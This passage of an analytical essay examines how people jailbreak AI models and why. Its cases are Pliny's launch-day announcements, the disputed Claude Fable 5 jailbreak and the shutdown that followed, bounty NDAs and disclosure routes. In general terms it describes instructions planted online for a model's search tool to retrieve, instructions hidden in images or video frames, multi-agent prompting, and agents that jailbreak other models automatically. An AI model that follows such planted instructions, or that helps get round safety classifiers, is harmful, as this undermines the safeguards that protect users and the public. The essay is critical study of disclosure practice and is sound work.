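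Pliny's comments in 2024 suggest that ease matters as well as fame. Pliny told VentureBeat that GPT-4o was one of the easiest models to jailbreak, along with Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku, so it offered a lot of attention for little work. A famous chatbot can be one of the easiest targets, unlike important proteins, which may be difficult to crystallise.

Access to a model also affects who can attack it. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model on 3 September to business customers and security partners first. Most subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Business plans couldn't use it that day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day for a "messy" rollout and said wider access would start with Pro subscribers.

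News outlets reported no day-one jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra, even though jailbreaking such a prominent model would probably have brought fame. The staged launch may have kept most independent jailbreakers from accessing it. But news coverage since mid-August 2026 doesn't seem to include a day-one jailbreak of any other major model either, so the staged launch is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Safeguards may have improved, reporters may have lost interest, or jailbreakers may have posted successes that no news outlet covered.

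A staged launch changes the race to be first even when it doesn't prevent a jailbreak. People with early access may have contracts that limit what they can publish, and by the time more people get access, the first wave of publicity may have passed. A jailbreaker who wants attention could do better by targeting a less capable model that anyone can use on its first day.

### Old methods before new ones

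Trying a jailbreak that worked on an earlier model takes minutes, while inventing a new one may take days and still fail, so someone in a hurry has reason to try the old ones first.

0DIN's catalogue has the best figures on how often known jailbreaks could work on newer models. The number that succeeded fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8, a 30% drop, and then to 11 on Fable 5, an 88% drop.

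The eleven jailbreaks that still worked did so within hours of Fable 5's release and needed no new research, so anyone who already had one could have posted it on release day.

The comparison probably exaggerates the latest improvement, because 0DIN couldn't finish testing Fable 5. 0DIN doesn't give the size of its catalogue, so readers can't turn the counts into success rates, and it doesn't describe what each jailbreak got out of the model. Some of the eleven successes could have come from the older Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag, and 0DIN doesn't say whether it ruled this out.

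0DIN also sells a scanner that tests models for weaknesses, and it advertises the scanner on the same page as the counts. It benefits if customers believe old jailbreaks remain dangerous. But it could have published a more alarming result than a drop from 130 to 11, which makes the general trend easier to believe.

Jailbreaks can also be reused on models from companies other than Anthropic. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak someone had shared on social media for DeepSeek V3.2 still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

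The attack on Qwen shows another way to save time on launch day. Pliny said it took only eleven words, because the model's search tool could find instructions Pliny had planted online months earlier. In the illustration, timing starts at the model's release, but a jailbreaker can do much of the work before then. A jailbreak announced soon after release may therefore have taken a long time to prepare. Someone could even hold back a universal jailbreak until a launch that would bring it more attention.

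Pliny told VentureBeat that with a new model they first try to understand how it thinks, for instance by seeing whether it will play a role, write poems or decode text. They said they thoroughly enjoyed discovering new kinds of attack, such as hiding instructions in images or in a single frame of video. These methods take more imagination than copying an old prompt, and a person who cared only about speed would have little reason to develop them.

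Even so, a jailbreaker with no rivals would also start by reusing old methods, because that takes the least effort. Racing should make a difference later, when the old methods have failed and the jailbreaker has to choose between developing a new one and moving to an easier model. Records of those choices would be better evidence of racing's effect than the success of old prompts, but jailbreakers rarely publish them.

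As developers block more known jailbreaks, a private stock of old prompts becomes less useful. A jailbreaker who wants to be first has to prepare new methods in advance or choose a less protected subject or a different target.

### Quick demonstrations before measured success rates

Most people can recognise obscene song lyrics at a glance but can't tell whether a page of chemistry is correct. In the illustration, an easily recognised output raises μ because it persuades more of the audience in less time. That gives jailbreakers a reason to show lyrics or a familiar drug recipe even if the same method could produce something more serious. Showing obscene lyrics is also safer, since it doesn't put dangerous instructions online.

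The GPT-4o and Qwen announcements fit this expectation. The Fable 5 screenshots fit it less well because they included technical subjects that few followers could judge. However, a screenshot about explosives still looks alarming to someone who can't check it.

Neither lyrics nor an alarming screenshot shows how often a method works. If a prompt succeeds once in every 20 attempts on average, someone who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, and a screenshot of that success will look exactly like one from a prompt that works every time.

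Measuring reliability takes much longer. A method that works ten times in a row on one question could still fail as much as a quarter of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred successes in a row, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Testing a universal jailbreak means repeating this over many questions and having somebody judge whether each answer is correct and detailed enough to matter. Few jailbreakers could do all that in one afternoon, and the resulting success rate would get less attention than a screenshot.

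Developers have more time to test than jailbreakers do, and they test for different reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreak tests, which use a fixed set of prompts, and for tests over several turns of conversation. A fixed set lets a company compare one model with the next, but it can miss an attack that nobody thought to include. A jailbreaker needs only one successful attack outside that set, so their post can reveal a gap in the developer's tests without showing how large it is.

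A screenshot can also be enough for the jailbreaker's purpose. Someone who wants to show that a safeguard can fail needs only one genuine failure, but claiming that the safeguard is useless or that anyone could get the same result requires a success rate.

### Reasons other than the race

Jailbreakers might behave much the same without any reward for being first. People who like exploring chatbots are interested in new models, and release day is their first chance to try one. Fun was already a common motive among the people Inie and colleagues interviewed, at a time when the scene offered little fame. Pliny dislikes being told no, which would also draw them to a new and famous model.

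Jailbreakers may reuse old templates out of habit, since people who have spent months refining one kind of prompt will naturally try it on the next model. Popular chatbots may attract so many attacks because they are easy to access. Jailbreakers already use them and may already pay for them. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that they used ChatGPT or Claude for almost everything they did online.

Hill and Stein used structural genomics groups to separate racing from other explanations. The nearest equivalents in jailbreaking are government testers and bounty participants, whose success doesn't depend on posting first. As the theory would predict, they spend many hours on universal jailbreaks and test them against fixed sets of questions. But somebody pays them or offers them a prize to do this, and some have access that the public doesn't, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of priority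 as well as it did in structural biology.

An experiment could better test whether the race affects how jailbreakers work. Researchers could give jailbreakers the same unreleased model, tell half of them that only the first success would receive public credit, and promise the others equal credit for any success within a week. If the race matters, the first-only group should test less, reuse more old prompts and choose easier subjects than the other group, but the two should behave much alike if curiosity and habit explain most of what jailbreakers do.

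Until somebody runs such a test, the strongest case for an effect of racing rests on how soon people test a model and how little they test it before announcing a result. Curiosity can explain why someone tries a model on launch day, but not why they would announce a result before checking whether it works a second time. Excitement might explain that, and so might the wish to share something while friends are still talking about the model. The choice of famous models is weaker evidence of a race because nearly every other explanation predicts it too.

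### What automation changes

AI models can now do some of the attacking themselves. Promptfoo summarises research in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, jailbroke other models with a reported success rate of about 97% and no specialist human help. Black & White Path's *OPUS‑4.7 Self‑Jailbreak* describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 that took less than 20 minutes to devise a jailbreak covering five of six categories of attack. In May 2026 an automated agent reportedly broke DeepSeek V4 in six minutes. That is plausible because a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on V4-Pro, but breaking a weakly guarded model quickly is weak evidence of how the same agent would do against strong classifiers.

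Automation could make the race much more hurried. If rivals in the illustration took 30 minutes on average and 1/μ remained 12 hours, the best time to post would be after 29 minutes, with only 4% of the audience persuaded. Nobody could check much by hand in that time.

But agents can also repeat a prompt hundreds of times and grade the answers. If testing speeds up as much as finding jailbreaks does, the jailbreaker can post after 24 minutes and still persuade a third of the audience, as in the original example. So automation lowers the quality of the evidence only if it speeds up finding jailbreaks more than testing them. Grading is probably the bottleneck, since an automated grader can mistake a confident wrong answer for a dangerous one. Followers also still need time to try the prompt themselves.

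Attacks that take little human effort should also change which models people target. A person working by hand usually spends launch day on the famous model. Someone with an agent can attack several new models at once, including obscure ones, and then decide which success to post. Jailbreaking the famous model would still bring the publicity, but attackers would no longer spend all their effort on it.

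Automation lowers start-up costs, which may also bring in more competitors. Tiokhin and colleagues found that higher start-up costs reduced the harm from rewarding priority. As more people run similar agents, a lead of a few minutes may show only who had the faster connection or started their program first. To stand out, a jailbreaker would then have to do something the common agents can't, such as finding a universal jailbreak for a model with strong classifiers.

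## How jailbreaks are announced, reported and credited

Pliny announces jailbreaks on X in much the same form each time. Pliny opens with an alert line, then declares the company "pwned" (hackers' slang for thoroughly beaten) and the model "liberated". A few screenshots follow, showing answers that the model should have refused to give, and then a sign-off. Pliny sometimes adds a few words about the method.

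Pliny's jailbreak announcements usually leave out how many attempts were made and how often the method succeeds, so readers can't tell a dependable jailbreak from a lucky one. A screenshot shows a single answer chosen by the person who posted it, usually without saying whether anyone checked that answer, which matters even if the reader is an expert. In a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic gives a lower score to a method that produces many answers when only some of them work, because the attacker then needs the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

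Announcements rarely establish which model wrote the answer. That hardly mattered when a chatbot ran on one model, but Fable 5 could pass a question to the older Opus 4.8 mid-task, and an answer from Opus 4.8 is no evidence of what Fable 5 itself would refuse.

### Why the form suits a feed

Someone scrolling through X may look at a post for only a second or two, which is long enough to see "pwned" or "liberated" and understand who beat whom. Regular followers probably recognise the layout before reading a word, and the screenshots look like proof to anyone who stops.

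Suppose Pliny wrote instead that a method had worked in 6 of 40 attempts, that nobody had checked the chemistry, and that an older model might have written two of the answers. A security researcher would learn much more from that post, but most followers would have less reason to repost it, and the company could quote each admission back at Pliny.

People who repost an announcement risk very little. If the claim turns out weaker than it looked, the correction comes later in a separate post, which many who saw the original will miss.

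A company's denial can help the jailbreaker by giving reporters the other side of a story that began as an X post. SecurityWeek's headline about Fable 5 focused on Anthropic's denial, as did VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Both articles brought Pliny's claim to readers who don't follow Pliny. Anthropic had no good alternative, since silence would have left the claim unanswered during launch week.

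### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Pliny announced the jailbreak on 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5. Pliny credited "multi-agent" prompting, in which several AI agents work on an attack together, and said it had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives.

Onlookers asked whether Opus 4.8 had written the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that professional testers also had trouble telling. Users normally saw a notice when Opus 4.8 took over (Fortune, 2026), but Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. A screenshot cropped to the answer would show neither the notice nor the log.

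The subjects Pliny asked about made a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 likely. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. In Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. An attack that used several agents could also have produced a single answer written partly by each model. Readers couldn't have told which model wrote the text by judging its quality, because Fable 5 scored only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 on a broad index of ten tests, and Fable 5's score included some answers that Opus 4.8 had written.

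There are also reasons to think that Fable 5 wrote some of the answers. In the API, which lets software connect directly to the model, a flagged request was refused unless the user had turned on the switch to Opus 4.8. An answer that Pliny got through the API would therefore probably have come from Fable 5, but SecurityWeek doesn't report whether Pliny used it. A question about psychological manipulation is also outside the classifiers' scope, so they should not have sent it to Opus 4.8.

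Anthropic attributed some of the outputs to another model and dismissed the rest as public information. It also told SecurityWeek that a wider review of recent use had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Anthropic had records to search because it requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks.

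A review like this can still miss a successful attack, especially if the software that searches the records makes the same mistake as the classifier. SecurityWeek also doesn't match Anthropic's verdicts to particular screenshots, so readers can't tell which ones the company attributed to another model. It doesn't mention Pliny publishing complete records of the sessions or Anthropic naming the model behind each screenshot, either of which could have answered the question.

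Anthropic's draft scale reasonably measures a jailbreak's danger by comparing what the jailbreak provides with what an attacker could already get elsewhere. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have scored highly, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same output would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A screenshot can't show this difference, since it depends on what other tools can do.

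But Pliny had announced that they beat the model's refusals, and a refusal can fail even when the answer is harmless. Most likely, Pliny did get past some of Fable 5's trained refusals, another model (probably Opus 4.8) wrote part of what they posted, and the screenshots didn't show the classifiers failing on a seriously dangerous request.

### Who got the credit for the shutdown

On the evening of 12 June, the US export-control order took Fable 5 offline for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Pliny's jailbreak was two days old and probably the only one most people had heard of.

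Anthropic named nobody in its statement that night. It said the government had given it only spoken evidence of one potential jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. That description doesn't resemble Pliny's announcement, which covered several subjects and credited several agents working together.

Reporters had linked the jailbreak to Amazon by the next day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June and told them about a report in which its researchers had jailbroken the model. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, also traced the order to Amazon's researchers. An Amazon spokesperson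 told Axios that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

The administration's side gave a similar account. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that a person close to the White House told the news outlet Semafor that the partner was Amazon. Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account was partly second-hand. But "trusted partner" is a poor description of Pliny, since Anthropic was publicly disputing Pliny's claim that week.

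Sacks and Anthropic agreed about where the finding came from, but on little else. Sacks said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he rejected the company's view that the jailbreak wasn't serious. Their agreement about the source is good evidence because neither side had an obvious reason to protect Pliny from blame or deny them credit.

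#### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic gave her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

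The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They asked the models to repair the code instead. In several further steps, some manual, they turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris said these were ordinary requests from defenders and didn't bypass the safeguards at all. Her opinion deserves some caution, because Anthropic had chosen her as a reader and she had signed an open letter against the order. Her description of the experiment is more reliable, since Amazon and the government had both seen the findings and could have corrected any factual errors.

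On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Its first statement had left this out. The code may be the work that Moussouris described as testing repairs, because a script that checks whether a repair holds may have to try the attack. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The omission favoured Anthropic, although the missing detail did not show that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous.

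#### How Pliny came to be credited

On 16 June, three days after the reports about Amazon, 0DIN called Pliny's post the "proximate cause" of the shutdown and said one researcher's jailbreak had "helped strip a flagship model from every customer worldwide". The evidence it gave was that the post had been prominent enough to attract a regulator's attention.

0DIN also quoted a sentence saying that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is impossible, and attributed it to the statement that accompanied the model. That exact sentence appears in Anthropic's statement of 12 June, which also describes the code-repair finding. 0DIN therefore seems to have quoted from a document that described the real finding.

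Others linked Pliny to the order without quite claiming that Pliny caused it. Under a heading about why the government acted, AIxploria's *The US Government Just Pulled the Plug on Claude Fable 5* reports that the government believed someone had found a jailbreak, then introduces Pliny in the next sentence. VPNCentral covers Pliny's claim and the order in one article that doesn't mention Amazon. A reader of either could easily conclude that Pliny had caused the shutdown.

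| Date in June 2026 | Account | Who found the jailbreak behind the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic's first statement | Not named |
| 13 June | Sacks, on X | A trusted partner of Anthropic and the government |
| 13 June | Axios and Washington Examiner | Amazon researchers |
| 16 June | 0DIN | Pliny |
| 30 June | Anthropic's later account | Amazon researchers |

The mistake was easy to make on the first night. Anthropic and Pliny both used the word "jailbreak", and only Pliny's jailbreak came with a name and pictures. Amazon's researchers had written a paper that the public couldn't read, so a writer looking for something to show or link to would find Pliny's post first. The mistake is harder to excuse four days later, when a search for the cause would have turned up Amazon.

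Pliny's post could still have played some part. At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, and Axios doesn't report what they discussed. Officials may also have seen the post themselves. Semafor's source gave another reason for the order, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. No official cites Pliny in any of these accounts.

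The credit also added to Pliny's reputation for having power over large companies, because it suggested that one person's post could get the US government to act. But Pliny wants people to have more access to models, and the same story made Pliny responsible for everyone losing access to one.

### The story of a second shutdown

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. A story then spread on social media that a new jailbreak by Pliny had taken the model offline again on 2 July.

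Anthropic's statements contradict the claim that Fable 5 was shut down on 2 July. Its post on the safeguards, published after the model's return, described Fable 5 as available globally to all users. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the same on 3 July. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for some models* (2026), an entry on the company's public status page, records a fault on 7 July that mainly affected Fable 5. The rate of successful requests returned to normal that evening, which means the model was in service.

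These records don't rule out a brief technical fault on 2 July, which some users might have mistaken for a shutdown, especially after what happened in June. But Anthropic announced the first suspension the day it happened, and the only update to its notice about the model's return, dated 1 July, confirms that access was back.

The story probably sounded plausible because people already believed the mistaken account of what happened in June. Anyone who knew that the first order followed a private report from Amazon would have had less reason to expect a post on X to shut the model down within a day.

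Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) had earlier made the opposite mistake about Fable 5. It reported that Anthropic had restored the model's API on 19 June, and gave new benchmark scores and advice for developers, while Anthropic's status page still listed the model as suspended. On 22 June, Tech Jacks Solutions withdrew the article and left a note explaining the error at the same address, so old links led to the correction. The July rumour had no single page to correct because it had spread through many separate social media posts.

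### Headlines and the articles beneath them

Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, used "claims" in its headline about Pliny's announcement but "Jailbreaks" in the page title, which browsers show in a tab and search engines often display. Someone who saw only the page title would have taken the jailbreak as established rather than as Pliny's assertion.

Schneier, a widely read writer on computer security, treated the jailbreak as fact in both places. The title of his blog post described Fable 5 as "Jailbroken Within Days", and in the two-sentence text he wrote that the model had guardrails against creating cyberattacks and that someone had bypassed them. He didn't mention Anthropic's denial, although readers were still discussing the post in late June, well after SecurityWeek had reported the denial.

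Readers who would doubt a triumphant post on X may trust Schneier, so two sentences from him can make a claim more credible than thousands of reposts would. They can also obscure where the claim came from. One commenter complained about the link in his post and supplied the address of Pliny's original announcement. Another, Matthias Urlichs, came closer than the post to addressing how easily other people could use the method. He asked what the jailbreak actually meant and answered "not much", reasoning that Pliny seemed to have needed all their tricks and experience to achieve it and that most users could never do the same.

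SecurityWeek did better by putting the dispute in its headline and both positions in the article. VPNCentral also used "claims" and "alleged", and warned that the system prompt Pliny had posted might be incomplete or altered. But its account of the order left out Amazon, the main cause, which could give readers the wrong idea despite the careful wording about the jailbreak.

The Washington Examiner's headline about Amazon described researchers using Anthropic's AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses, which is almost exactly what happened. It didn't use the word "jailbreak". It was duller than a headline about a hacker who had defeated the world's newest model, and that may help explain why the hacker story lasted.

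Other people's claims get the same treatment as Pliny's. After Fable 5 returned, an independent researcher said the model had helped plan an attack using a network of hijacked household devices, while rival models had refused. Notebookcheck put the attribution at the end of its headline, *Fable 5 still helps plan cyberattacks after its big comeback, researcher claims* (2026), so a reader might see only the accusation on a small screen or in a shortened link.

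### When a short post is enough

A short announcement can still be right. Anyone could test Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak, for example, by pasting it into ChatGPT. Omitting the success rate matters less when the prompt is public, because thousands of people can find out roughly how often it works. They can do this faster than a company can prepare a statement, and without having to trust the company or the jailbreaker.

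People had less chance to try the Fable 5 jailbreak themselves. SecurityWeek mentions screenshots and a supposed system prompt, but no ready-made prompt for readers to try. An attack with several agents is also harder to copy than a single block of text. They had a little over two days before the model became unavailable, and Anthropic had changed the safeguards by the time it returned.

Outsiders could check the system prompt more easily, by comparing it with Anthropic's published version. Patsakis and colleagues found a close match for one leaked copy. This supports the view that such leaks are generally reliable, though it doesn't confirm every line of the one Pliny posted. 0DIN also found that some known jailbreaks worked on the first day, which makes it more believable that Pliny got something out of the model.

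Pliny could have made the announcement much more convincing by adding a screen recording, which would have shown any notice of a switch to Opus 4.8, and a short line giving the number of attempts. Pliny could also have put the same questions to Opus 4.8 without a jailbreak. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Amazon's finding by giving the task to weaker models. If Opus 4.8 had answered freely, followers would have known that the jailbreak added little. A refusal would have made the screenshots harder for Anthropic to dismiss.

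## Publishing at once or reporting privately

Anyone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whether to publish it at once or report it privately to the developer first. Posting it on X brings credit within minutes, but someone may misuse it before the developer fixes the model. A private report gives the developer time to fix it, but the finder then depends on the developer for a reply, a fair assessment and permission to talk about it. In July 2026 Pliny tried something in between by announcing a jailbreak but withholding the method.

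| Route | Credit | Money | Legal risk | Chance of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the full method | Immediate | None directly | Publicly admits breaking the developer's terms | Good for a hosted model if the developer notices, poor for downloaded copies |
| Announce it, withhold the method | Immediate, but rests on trust | None directly | Much the same | Depends on a separate private report |
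| Enter a company's bounty | Little without the company's consent | Possibly large, never certain | Low for the attack, but talking later breaches the NDA | Good, on the company's timetable |
| Send an uninvited report | None until the finder publishes | Usually none | Unclear, because promises not to sue often leave out jailbreaks | Anything from a repair to silence |

### Where a finder can send a report

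*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the private reporting routes. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Both have reported jailbreaks to companies. They argue for an independent body to handle such reports, and an organisation like FAR.AI could expect work from it.

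In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers found to have a definite way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The finder has to be accepted as a participant and sign an NDA before submitting anything.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they run for reporting security flaws. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work by several kinds of specialist, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. The form for legal complaints warns that Google may do nothing. Neither option has a place to describe the method, which an engineer would need to block it. Barton-Cooper and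 Gleave also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can learn to stop a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent evidence of a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI provides and received only an automated reply. Michael Fire and Lior Rokach also warned several developers about a universal jailbreak. According to Futurism, they said that some companies never answered and others told them jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes.

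Having contacts at the companies helps only to a limited extent. Gleave knows people at most of them and says they listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is and decide for themselves when to act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a company acknowledges a report and someone is later harmed, the acknowledgement could help a court find the company negligent. The motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence of it in any particular case, and an overworked team would leave the same emails unanswered.

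#### What the NDAs forbid

Anthropic's bounty terms bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A participant may therefore have to stay silent about a jailbreak years after it stopped working.

The terms are also unclear about whether participants may warn other companies. A universal jailbreak found on one company's model may work on a rival's, but a participant who tells the rival could breach their contract.

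Some secrecy is reasonable, since a working prompt can do harm until the developer has blocked it. But under coordinated disclosure, researchers traditionally stayed silent for only a few months. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later reviewed Amazon's findings on Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

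The companies also grade submissions themselves, using criteria that participants often can't see. A company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to mark down an attack that beats them. Companies don't always do this. In 2025, Anthropic paid two people who hadn't qualified for a prize. But a participant who disagrees with a rejection can't publish the jailbreak and let others judge.

#### Why people post on X

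According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, jailbreakers must either lock up their findings indefinitely or publish them, and many post them on X. They point to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where most of the reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty was critical. One user said the subject was very much their area but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Such comments can't show how many capable people stay away, because those happy to sign had little reason to comment.

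Bad channels are only part of the explanation, since Pliny has chosen a public audience at least once when a private route with prize money was open. On 6 August 2025 Pliny announced on X a jailbreak of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI had just released. OpenAI had started a $500,000 red-teaming challenge at the same time, and Dataconomy (2025) noted that Pliny had gone public instead of submitting the finding privately. Keeping the jailbreak secret would have achieved less than usual, though, because OpenAI couldn't fix copies of the models that people had already downloaded.

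### The jailbreak Pliny kept back

On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced a universal jailbreak that they said worked on all the leading models. This time they withheld the method for a disclosure period, saying they feared further model bans. Six weeks earlier, a US government order had taken Fable 5 offline.

Researchers normally delay publication to protect people an attack might harm. Pliny wanted to protect access to the models, which is consistent with their campaign against restrictions. A delay for either reason would give the companies time for repairs, provided Pliny had told them how the jailbreak worked.

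The announcement fits that reason less well. An official who reads that every leading model has been jailbroken may be as alarmed as one who sees the prompt, or more so, because without the prompt nobody can show that the jailbreak is minor. Someone who cared only about avoiding a ban would have written to the companies and said nothing in public. Pliny probably also wanted the credit or wanted to pressure the companies, or both.

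No company seems to have confirmed the jailbreak by early December 2026, and Pliny doesn't seem to have released it. There is no public record of which companies Pliny told, if any. Companies may still be fixing it, or may have fixed it without saying so. The jailbreak may also have worked less widely than Pliny thought. Four months is not very long for an embargo, so the delay alone is weak evidence against Pliny's claim.

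The closest independent test appeared five days after the announcement. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Pliny's claim is easy to believe for those two. Everything FAR.AI tried against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and it found no universal jailbreak for either at an estimated cost below $14,000.

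That makes the claim surprising for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't refute it. An expert may have a method that FAR.AI didn't try, and AISI did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. Pliny may also have meant something less demanding by "universal". A template that gets a familiar drug recipe out of every model is much easier to find than one that gets past the classifiers guarding against biological weapons.

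#### Claiming priority without publishing

Scientists have long had ways to claim a discovery while keeping it secret. In 1676 Robert Hooke published an anagram, and two years later he revealed that it spelled out, in Latin, the law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. The anagram let him prove afterwards that he had already made the discovery, without letting anyone else use it in the meantime.

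A jailbreaker can do the same with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a text. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string, and recovering a long text from its hash is practically impossible. The jailbreaker posts the hash on launch day and the prompt months later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that the exact prompt existed on launch day.

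A hash can't show that the prompt worked. Someone could post hashes of fifty untested prompts and later reveal only the one that worked. To rule that out, a person both sides trust would have to test the prompt when the hash is posted and report the result.

Pliny could claim priority with less than this because they already have so many followers. If a rival published a jailbreak in the autumn that worked on every leading model, Pliny's followers would remember hearing about one in July, even if the two methods had nothing in common. A vague announcement helps, because more of what others find later will seem to match it.

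Announcing a jailbreak before releasing the method also changes the race described earlier, in which every hour of testing gave rivals another hour to post. A jailbreaker who withholds the method can claim to be first after a few minutes and then test for months. But someone who hasn't tested anything can make the same claim.

Outsiders can't check such a claim because they don't have the prompt and, after a while, can't test it against the same safeguards. Anthropic warns that it may change its classifiers in response to feedback and to how they perform in real use. If a disclosure period goes well, the jailbreak no longer works by the time its finder publishes it, so outsiders who test it can't tell it from one that never worked.

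A break-in can be simpler to prove. On 25 July, the day after Pliny's announcement, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains that they wanted to prove what they could reach without reading anything sensitive. They used an employee's account to propose a change to OpenAI's private code, which left a numbered entry that OpenAI could look up. A jailbreak of a hosted model may also leave traces in a company's records, so the companies could probably confirm or deny Pliny's claim if Pliny told them where to look. But they have as much reason to say nothing as Pliny had to make the claim.

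### What quieter finders get

AISI developed universal jailbreaks that could get GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, to help with cyberattacks. AISI already knew whom to contact at OpenAI. Davies says the team has spent two years working with most of the leading developers. Its staff are paid a salary whether or not they are first, so they can give a company time before publishing.

When a jailbreak is reported privately, the credit goes to an institution, and sometimes even the institution gets none. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention the jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol as the latest example of its kind but don't name who found it. It is also unclear what OpenAI changed in response, which is common when the tester and the company deal with each other in private.

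AISI does publish some of its work, including a description of an automated method for developing universal jailbreaks that succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers and a classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5. AISI presents the publication as part of its responsible disclosure process and says it believes this was the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's classifiers. So a government body also values being first, but it can tell the companies before it publishes.

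Barton-Cooper had a harder time. In September 2025, while producing data for another research project, Barton-Cooper found that one prompt template could jailbreak models from several companies. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours, and checking it on others took about three days. Contacting the developers took much longer, using official programmes or, where there were none, personal acquaintances. Some developers fixed the problem, but others kept releasing vulnerable models. Barton-Cooper published an account about a year after the discovery, without the prompt or the details that would help someone rebuild it.

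Meanwhile Pliny had published a jailbreak of GPT-5.2 based on a similar idea. Barton-Cooper says the two worked independently and that Barton-Cooper's unpublished version came slightly earlier. They do not appear to have quarreled over it, but Pliny's followers had already seen Pliny's version, and few would have heard of the other. Messages to the developers could prove the earlier date, though most people who follow launch-day jailbreaks are unlikely to ask for them.

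Barton-Cooper did gain from waiting. A measured test on 23 models persuades specialists in a way that a few screenshots can't, and it made the proposals with Gleave more convincing. Recognition from specialists is useful to someone at a research organisation, but it would be less useful to a pseudonymous jailbreaker whose reputation depends on beating new models quickly.

### The case for publishing at once

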